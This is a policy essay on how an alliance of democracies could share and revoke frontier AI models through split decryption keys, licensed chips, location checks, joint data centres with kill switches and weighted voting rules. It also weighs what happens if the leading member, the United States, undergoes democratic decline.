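Any two shares determine the line and therefore the secret. Brisia and Corvia see that the value rises by 3 from x = 2 to x = 3, so the multiplier is 3. Going back two steps from Brisia's 0 gives −6, which is 7 modulo 13. Arden and Corvia see the value change from 10 to 3 over two steps, which is −7, or 6 modulo 13. The multiplier is therefore 3, and going back one step from Arden's 10 gives 7.

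One share alone reveals nothing about the secret. Brisia knows only that the line passes through 0 at x = 2, and every possible secret from 0 to 12 fits exactly one such line. If the secret were 5, for example, the multiplier would be 4. Real keys use the same arithmetic with numbers about 78 digits long.

#### Six of nine founders

Forethought proposes that, if technically feasible, the nine founders of its "Intelsat for AGI" could decrypt the weights only when two-thirds of them, or six, agreed. The dealer would use a curve with five random multipliers instead of a line with one, because it takes six points to fix such a curve and five reveal nothing about the key.

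A founder that became a dictatorship could not decrypt the weights alone. It also could not stop the others from decrypting them, because decryption takes six founders and eight would remain. Any four founders could block decryption by withholding their key shares. Forethought's threshold counts founders, so the 52% of votes it gives the United States would give that country no extra power to decrypt the weights.

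The arrangement also makes theft much harder. Nine plain copies, each with a 5% yearly risk of theft, gave a 37% chance of losing the model. If thieves must instead steal six of nine shares, each at the same risk, the chance falls to about one in 870,000. That figure assumes independent thefts, and thieves would probably target the running model, so the true risk would be much higher.

To run the model, somebody has to combine the six key shares, and whoever sees the complete key can keep it. The members must therefore send their shares into a protected chip that combines them internally, and the earlier points about breaking such chips apply here too. Sharing the key controls who can start the model, but it doesn't protect the model afterwards if the state that owns the server can open the chip.

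Revocation also requires that whoever trains the model keep no unencrypted copy. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a way to do this, called model locking. The chips encrypt the weights during training, before any leave the machine, and an oversight body or several parties jointly control the key. The paper acknowledges that this wouldn't stop the laboratory that trained the model from misusing it internally.

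#### Removing a member's share

When a member leaves, the others can replace their shares without changing the secret. In the small example, Arden and Brisia agree on a second line that passes through zero, such as 5x, and add it to the first. The new line is 7 + 8x, so their new shares are 2 and 10 (modulo 13), and the secret is still 7. If Corvia combines its old 3 with Arden's new 2, it gets 8 instead of 7. But any two old shares still reveal the secret, so Arden and Brisia must both destroy theirs. In the six-of-nine scheme, an expelled founder would need old shares from five of the other eight members, so at least four of those eight would have to destroy theirs to prevent the founder from recovering the secret.

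#### Small-scale use

Shared control works at a small scale. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic loaded a model and Britain's AI Security Institute loaded a set of biology questions into a protected part of a server. Neither could see the other's material, and each could approve or refuse every computation. The evaluation took under two hours. But the trial involved two cooperative parties and used GPT-2, a small 2019 model that anyone can download.

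Since 2010, the body that runs the internet's address system has needed at least three of seven trusted volunteers present to use its master key. When the 2020 pandemic stopped the volunteers from travelling, they posted their physical keys to the staff, who signed nine months of records at once instead of the usual three. An alliance with a similar rule would face the same temptation to loosen it in an emergency.

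Ansari considers shared control of large training runs speculative and knows of no prototype. The unanswered questions include who the signatories should be and what happens when one doesn't reply.

### Chips that need permission

Another approach is to use chips that need a licence to run. A key protects one encrypted model, but these chips stop running everything when the licence lapses, including an unencrypted copy that a member has stolen.

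*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the licence as a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computation. When the chip has done that much work, it shuts down or slows until the operator gets a new licence. In a RAND version that Ansari describes, the chip slows to 1% of its normal speed. A regulator could attach conditions to renewal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests renewing only if samples of the chip's memory match the activity its owner has declared.

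The cheapest approach is a firmware update, a change to the chip's built-in software, which needs no new hardware. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimated that an update could add licensing to existing chips within a year if they had certain common security features, which the H100 appears to have. Nobody has shipped such an update. A licence check built into the chip itself would be harder to bypass, but Ansari cites an estimate that the new chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. An expelled member could also run its copy on chips without the feature, including Chinese ones and every AI chip sold so far.

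#### Location checks

A chip can also help show where it is. A trusted server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number and returns it, and the server times the exchange. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Someone who hasn't stolen the chip's signing key can only make it look farther away. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

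Location checks are good at catching a member that passes chips to a third country, but they are nearly useless against democratic backsliding, because a chip used by the interior ministry of a declining democracy is still in its approved location.

American legislation concentrates on smuggling. The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved on 26 March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026), would require exporters to secure advanced chips against diversion. The Congressional Budget Office lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible methods, and expects enforcement to cost $12 million up to 2031 (*H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026). An August 2025 draft, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), would have required every covered chip to have a mechanism for verifying its location. The later committee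 text gives the Commerce Department a year to require security mechanisms and lets it choose which ones.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a non-lawyer who quotes the bill, objects to the bill's call for "periodic" audits. An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the chips first. The objection is fair, and a treaty should call for "short-notice" audits instead.

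The industry is divided over whether tracking would work. Its trade association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible", but Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist, said in an interview that Nvidia's representatives told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate, the first legislative proposal close to the expiring licences that researchers describe.

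On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled support for the chip bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that his was the last approval needed to attach three of them to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Even if the Chip Security Act becomes law this way, it won't let Washington switch off a chip in an allied country.

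#### Who would accept an off-switch

Resistance from foreign buyers is the main obstacle to remote disabling. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese market, and Nvidia replied that its chips have no kill switches. Ansari considers the objection more political than technical, because many states would refuse to give one government that much power over them.

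The 2025 text of the American bill, in ETO AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), suggests that in return for security mechanisms, more partner countries could receive larger shipments. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also prefers hardware controls to a blunt embargo, but acknowledges that leading AI states may not want verification in their own chips. A shared licensing authority would make the bargain easier to accept. *Resourced Authority* (2026) places the real authority in the key that signs the licences, and using that key could require several members' approval. Buyers would still worry about hidden flaws. Aarne and Petrie warn that a bloc that designed the licence mechanism might be able to exploit deliberate weaknesses to restrict another bloc's chips.

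### Joint data centres and shared kill switches

An alliance can also keep the weights in a few data centres that its members run together. Forethought proposes spreading these data centres across the founding countries, with half of the computing power in the United States, and giving the leaders of every founding country access to a kill switch.

A kill switch that erases the decryption key from the protected chips works better than one that only cuts the power, since the site's owner can turn the power back on. Once the key is erased, the site would hold an encrypted file that nobody could run until six founders supplied their key shares again. Any one founder could erase the key within seconds, without a vote.

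The host state could still send soldiers and cut the outside lines before anyone triggered a shutdown. One answer is to have the chips erase the key unless they receive a signal from the founders every few minutes. Cutting the cable would then erase the key, but a storm or a hacker might do so too. The locks on the bombs at Incirlik didn't depend on a signal, but a stolen bomb can't be copied the way stolen weights can.

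Resident inspectors would make a quiet seizure harder. Ansari considers physical inspection possible today, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. An alliance with a handful of sites could keep staff from several members at each one day and night. Aarne and Petrie suggest similar staffing for factories that make security chips, with one person from each major bloc always on site.

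A switch that any founder can press is open to misuse. If each of nine founders had a 1% chance per year of pressing it in a quarrel or by mistake, the model would stop working about once every 12 years. Requiring two founders to act would make such shutdowns rarer but give a host planning a seizure more time.

| Design | Who can revoke | How fast | What defeats it | Exists in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
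| Encrypted weights on protected chips | The supplier | At the next restart | Physical attack by the owner | Yes, as a commercial product |
| Expiring keys | Whoever renews them | Within one term | Physical attack, false clock | Parts exist; used for films |
| Six-of-nine key sharing | Any four founders | At the next restart or expiry | Six founders colluding, physical attack after decryption | Mathematics yes, AI use only in small trials |
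| Chip licences | Whoever signs them | When the licence runs out | Chips without the feature | Designs only |
| Location checks | Nobody; they only report | Not applicable | A chip that never moves | Partly; bill before Congress |
| Joint data centres with kill switches | Any founder | Seconds | Seizure by the host state | Inspections yes, the rest no |

### Revocable in peace, unreliable in war

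Any feature that lets partners stop a member's model also lets them stop it when the member needs it most. If Brisia's ships spend 60 days at sea without a connection, their keys must last at least 60 days, so revocation can take that long. A model that needed a renewal signal every five minutes would be useless on those ships.

The Claude Fable 5 cut-off and the talk of suspending Spain give members practical reasons to worry. Suppose a founder under attack has to restart its servers and needs five of the other eight to send their shares. If each has an independent 80% chance of agreeing, the founder gets enough shares 94% of the time. At 60%, it gets enough only 59% of the time. In a controversial war, the allies would confer first and many would refuse together, so the odds could be much worse.

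Hardware can also make sharing permanent. Aarne and Petrie describe transferring a model to another state's protected chips so that the recipient can't extract the weights or remove the safeguards, but the supplier can't take the model back or see how the recipient uses it. A state falling behind in AI would prefer this, since a model it can lose at any time does little for its security. Aarne and Petrie also consider the opposite arrangement, in which each bloc could disable much of the others' computing power through operating licences. They expect blocs would rarely use this veto and would mostly use it as leverage in negotiations.

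Britain's nuclear weapons fall between these extremes. Britain can launch its Trident missiles without American permission, but it draws them from a stock that the United States maintains. An independent British commission concluded in 2014 that, without American cooperation, the force would probably last months rather than years. The United States could therefore end the arrangement over time, but it couldn't stop Britain from launching in the middle of a war.

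Long keys would give an AI alliance something similar. Democratic decline is slow, so partners would rarely need to revoke a copy overnight because of it. If the alliance issued a six-month key every month, a navy would always have at least five months of use left, and its copy would still stop working within six months of a decision to cut it off. A police ministry, which has no claim to wartime independence, could get only one-week keys or hosted access. The government could try to move a naval server into the police ministry, so the naval keys should also cap the number of words the model can process. A government that knew it was losing the model could also use those six months to try to break the chip's protections.

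## What if the leading member is the one in decline?

Most of these rules assume that the stronger party disciplines a weaker member, as when the EU froze Hungary's money and Mercosur's larger members suspended Paraguay. But in most plans for an AI alliance, one country would host the models, own most of the chips and have the most votes. If democracy declined in that country, it could still cut off its partners, and they would have little to withhold in return. Only the United States fits that leading role today, and scholars have been arguing since 2025 about how far its democracy has already declined.

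### The argument over American democracy

In 2025 the United States fell to 51st of 179 countries on V-Dem's liberal democracy index. Only 36 of V-Dem's 25,464 yearly scores, which go back to 1789, show a larger one-year drop than the US score did that year. The largest, in the Netherlands in 1940, followed the German invasion. Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* (2026) reports that the United States tied with Germany for the highest score in the G7 in 2015 and now has the lowest.

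Levitsky and Way (2026) go further in *Competitive Authoritarianism in America*, arguing that the United States has become a competitive authoritarian regime, where elections are real but the government abuses state institutions to tilt them. Their evidence includes the administration's use of the Justice Department and the FBI against critics, universities, law firms and the press. Using eleven criteria from their earlier research, they find the regime comparable to Hungary's under Orbán and much milder than Russia's or Serbia's in the 1990s. They expect American wealth, business and civil society to stop the regime from becoming permanent.

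The congressional elections of November 2026 gave the optimists their best evidence. In September, the political scientist Frances Lee had predicted the usual loss of seats for the president's party. In Sides and Lee's *What the midterm showed about American democracy* (2026), she thinks that prediction was too cautious. Turnout was the second-highest for a midterm in more than a century. Republicans in North Carolina had redrawn the district map to win 11 of the 14 seats, but Democrats looked likely to take 10. President Trump, who had said he would accept only "honest" results, accepted the outcome, and so did most losing candidates. McFaul (2026), in *Democracy in America Bent but Did Not Break*, credits the courts, the press and mass protest, and says Trump's "autocratic project is now winding down".

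Lee and V-Dem can both be right because they mostly measure different things. The sharpest falls in V-Dem's American scores were in checks on the president, civil liberties and media freedom, while its election indicators hardly changed. The midterms show that voters can still take Congress away from the president's party, but not that prosecutors have stopped pursuing the president's critics. Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026), which covers July to mid-October, lists government accountability and media freedom as its two categories of "serious concern". Okafor (2026) argues in *What the Midterms Taught Us About the State of America’s Democracy* that American democracy is still "in the red" despite the Democratic victory.

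Levitsky and Way wrote before the vote that oppositions sometimes win unfair elections, as Hungary's did in April. That is true, but it means no election result could prove them wrong. The next two years will be a better test of their label, which will look too strong if the new Congress investigates the president and the administration obeys the courts.

The conservative columnist York (2026), in *What happened to the end of democracy?*, notes that 80% of voters who called the state of democracy the most important issue voted for Democrats. This figure doesn't show whether their concern is justified. Opinions also change with the party in power. Pew found that the share of Republicans who call American democracy a good example for other countries rose from 17% in 2024 to 38% in 2026, while among Democrats it fell from 22% to 12%. If an alliance's panel criticised the United States, about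 half the country, possibly including the party in government, would probably see the finding as partisan.

### Allies that share less with Washington

Some allies have already begun sharing less intelligence with the United States. In April 2025 the two Dutch intelligence services had not reduced their cooperation with it, according to DutchNews' *Security services still sharing data with US despite concerns* (2025). By October they were sharing less with Washington and working more closely with European partners, their directors, Erik Akerboom and Peter Reesink, told the newspaper de Volkskrant. DutchNews' *Dutch intelligence services now share less information with US* (2025) reports that the directors linked the change to Trump's increasingly autocratic course, and that American politics had never before directly shaped Dutch intelligence ties. Himes and Castro (2025), two Democratic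 members of Congress, wrote in a letter to the US director of national intelligence that the cuts included intelligence on Russia.

In September 2025 US forces began destroying boats they suspected of carrying drugs, killing the people aboard, and other governments objected. Bertrand (2025) reported in CNN's *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns* that Britain had stopped passing on intelligence about such boats because it believed the strikes were illegal. The British government would not confirm this, and told the Washington Examiner that the United States was its closest ally on security and intelligence (*UK stops sharing some intel with US over drug vessel strikes*, 2025). Canada kept working with the US Coast Guard but made clear it didn't want its intelligence used to target boats, according to the CNN report. Colombia's president ordered a suspension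 of intelligence dealings with American security agencies, though ministers soon said cooperation would continue.

*The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support*, a Just Security article published after Britain began withholding intelligence, put the death toll from the strikes at 83. This protected Britain from complicity but didn't stop the strikes. Only the Dutch services cited democratic decline as a reason, and they acted without a treaty clause, a vote or a public finding. The Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) describes a wider trend of American allies seeking more autonomy in intelligence.

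Smaller members of an AI alliance could withhold what they supply in the same way, including military data, test results and researchers. But they would have less to bargain with than they do in intelligence sharing. New Zealand's listening stations cover an ocean that the United States can't easily cover alone, whereas a country that only uses hosted models contributes little that the host would miss.

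### What 52% of the votes can do

Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" is the most detailed plan for a joint project, so its voting rules are a good test. MacAskill gives the United States 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% is reserved for countries in good standing, and the remaining 23% is for sale. Votes are proportional to equity, except that companies get none, and major decisions such as enforcement and treaty amendments need two-thirds of the vote.

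All the other countries together could hold at most 15 + 10 + 23 = 48%, so without US votes they could never penalise the United States or amend the treaty to make expulsion possible.

The United States might be able to make major decisions alone. If companies bought the whole 23%, only 77 of the 100 points would carry votes. The United States would hold 52 of those 77, or about 67.5%, just above two-thirds. It would reach exactly two-thirds once companies held 22 points, since 52 is two-thirds of 78. The draft treaty doesn't specify whether shares without votes count towards the total. If they don't, and unsold shares don't count either, the United States would have its two-thirds before companies bought any of the 23%.

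Requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree as well would prevent this, because the United States would have to persuade five of the other eight. That rule is in MacAskill's main text but not in the draft treaty, and any real treaty should restore it. Even then, the other founders could only block American proposals. They couldn't act against the United States, because that would also take two-thirds of the votes.

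The EU's rule that an accused state can't vote would solve that problem. Without the American votes, a two-thirds majority would take 32 of the remaining 48 points. The founders and the countries in good standing together have 25, so they would need 7 more from countries that had bought shares.

| How the votes are counted | United States | All others | Who can make a major decision |
|---|---|---|---|
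| Countries buy the whole 23% | 52% | 48% | The United States with about 15 points from others |
| Companies buy the whole 23%; only voting shares count | 67.5% | 32.5% | The United States alone |
| The same, with the founders' rule restored | 67.5% | 32.5% | The United States with five other founders |
| Countries buy the whole 23%; the accused United States can't vote | None | 48 points | The others, with 32 of the 48 points |
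| The United States limited to 40%, as in Intelsat after 1973 | 40% | 60% | The United States with about 27 points from others |

The United States would probably resist a rule that took away its vote when it was accused of a violation. MacAskill gives the country a majority of votes to make his plan feasible, reasoning that the most likely alternative is an American project with no foreign votes. The rule would be easier to accept if it applied to every member and covered only a short list of violations, such as seizing a shared data centre.

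### How American votes fell in Intelsat

The original Intelsat gave the United States even more power at first. Interim agreements in 1964 based votes on expected use of the satellites, which gave the United States 60.1% of the vote, according to Forethought's history of the organisation. New members would reduce that share, but never below 50.5%.

The allies still had some influence. Fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus 12.5 points from other members, so the United States needed some European support. For a few of these, such as budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if members hadn't agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 points, so Europe could delay a launch but not prevent it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

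The permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 limited the United States to 40% of the votes, however much it used the system. COMSAT, the American company that had managed the satellites, had to give up managing them by 1979. The United States had promised to renegotiate in return for a quick deal. It wanted control of the early choices, especially the type of satellite, and both sides expected the American technological lead to shrink.

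The American lead in AI might grow instead. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to give up influence later if it expects its dominance to increase. MacAskill's plan also calls for replacing the temporary treaty later, but a government that already hosted AGI would have little reason to make concessions. It would be safer for the first treaty to set a lower American voting share and the date it takes effect. A 40% limit would end the American majority, but the other members still could not reach two-thirds without the United States.

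### Would a coalition resist a dictator?

*Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) uses a simple model to argue that an AGI project is safer under several governments than under one. It assumes that each democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to turn the project into a dictatorship. If one leader controls the project, the risk is 20%. If four leaders would all have to take part, it is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. MacAskill and Hadshar also expect the other governments to oppose a member that becomes authoritarian.

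The calculation treats the leaders' ambitions as independent. A reader of the essay, posting as Ebenezer Dukakis, warned that failures could be correlated because people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their opponents at home. Suppose that in 10% of cases, a political wave across many countries raises each leader's chance of wanting a dictatorship to 70%, and that the chance is 14.4% otherwise. The average is still 20%, but the chance that all four leaders want a dictatorship rises to about 2.4%, roughly fifteen times the chance under independence.

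Whether a would-be dictator needs partners matters even more. If the host can take over the project alone, the risk returns to 20%, however many governments signed the treaty. A larger coalition is also more likely to include at least one would-be dictator. With nine founders, the chance is 1 − 0.8⁹, or 87%. The coalition protects its members only if such a leader can't act alone. If six of the nine would have to cooperate, the risk is about 0.3%, again assuming independence.

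A host government is well placed to take over AI projects on its territory. Under MacAskill's plan, a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would develop the AI under contract, and half of the computing power would be in the United States. Washington already gives such companies instructions, as it did with the June letter on Claude Fable 5 and the vetting of partner lists that The Next Web reported. The government didn't own the models or need an ally's vote in either case.

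### Counterweights that smaller members could hold

MacAskill proposes several physical checks because votes alone would not be enough. One is a split decryption key, which would keep the United States from opening a stored copy of the weights on its own but wouldn't protect a model already running in an American data centre. It also wouldn't stop the company's engineers from using what they had learned to train a new model, but training takes months, so the other members would have some time to respond.

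Spreading the data centres would give the other founders a way to respond if the United States seized its half, because the remaining eight could still combine six key shares and run the model on their half. But the draft treaty requires only that the second half be in "a Founding Member country or countries", so all of it could be in one country. It should be spread over at least three or four countries. American companies also own many more chips than those in the project's American half.

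It takes only one determined leader to use a shared kill switch. If each of the other eight founders had an independent 30% chance of using it during a seizure, there would be a 94% chance that at least one would. At 10% each, the chance would be 57%. But all eight would hesitate for similar reasons, since most rely on the United States for their defence, so the real chance could be much lower. A government would also be unlikely to announce a seizure. It might first replace the guards, then refuse visas to foreign inspectors, then cite an emergency. The switch works best in the early stages of a seizure, when the allies would be least sure they should use it.

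Control of chip-making equipment takes effect more slowly but is harder to take away. The other founders could stop supplying ASML's machines or South Korean memory chips. Forethought lists such threats, along with closing markets to American AI, among the ways to get the United States to join. But a supply ban would affect only future chips, and those already installed would keep working for years. Forethought's history notes that this leverage could disappear once the United States owned enough chips to develop AGI. ASML also depends on American parts, including the light source for its most advanced machines, so Washington could retaliate. TSMC is in Taiwan, which is outside the founding group.

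These limits make a prior coalition more valuable than any of the other checks. MacAskill suggests that a small group of democracies should agree on terms among themselves before they negotiate with the United States. The Europeans did this with Intelsat. They considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology, so they bargained as a bloc for the best deal available. The eight proposed founders would have more leverage than the Europeans had, because the United States needs their equipment and researchers. Their leverage would be greatest before signing, while Washington still wanted the chips, so they should insist then on the founders' rule, the ban on voting in one's own case and a fixed date for reducing the American share.

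A bloc of eight could split under pressure. Japan and South Korea fear China and North Korea more than they fear an undemocratic United States, and an American president could offer one member a better private deal. The bloc would need to agree beforehand that no member would sign alone. Forethought also warns that more equal bargaining power may slow the negotiations, as each side holds out for more.

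### An alliance without the United States

Other countries could instead build an alliance that the United States doesn't lead. All eight other proposed founders scored higher than the United States on V-Dem's liberal index for 2025. Rao (2026) reported in September, in *US allies strengthen middle-power ties on fears of longterm isolationism*, that Canada's prime minister was open to trade talks with Washington but would still diversify the country's ties.

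Such an alliance would control whatever it built, but it would start far behind. The European EFAI laboratory, for example, has a small budget. The members would also buy most of their AI chips from American designers, and Washington could stop those sales with another letter. They might still get useful models, because open-weight models trail the best public ones by only a few months. A government that fears being cut off may prefer a slightly older model that it controls.

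Excluding the United States wouldn't by itself create an alliance that can discipline its members. *The New Democracy Defenders* (Stuenkel and Feinberg, 2025) examines several groups of democracies. The Community of Democracies, which the American and Polish foreign ministers founded in 2000, had a secretariat with too little money and authority, and did nothing effective about Hungary, Thailand or Venezuela. A newer group, In Defense of Democracy, excludes the United States and is led by the left-wing leaders of Spain, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Uruguay. The moderate leaders who attended its first meeting were gone by the third. Stuenkel and Feinberg warned that a group tied to one political camp would not survive changes of government, and within weeks Chile had elected a right-wing president.

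An alliance of middle powers would also have a largest member, perhaps Germany, Japan or France. Under a two-thirds rule, the others can act against a member only if it holds less than a third of the votes. It would be sensible for the founding treaty to keep each member's share of both votes and computing power below a third, before any member holds more and would have to give some up.
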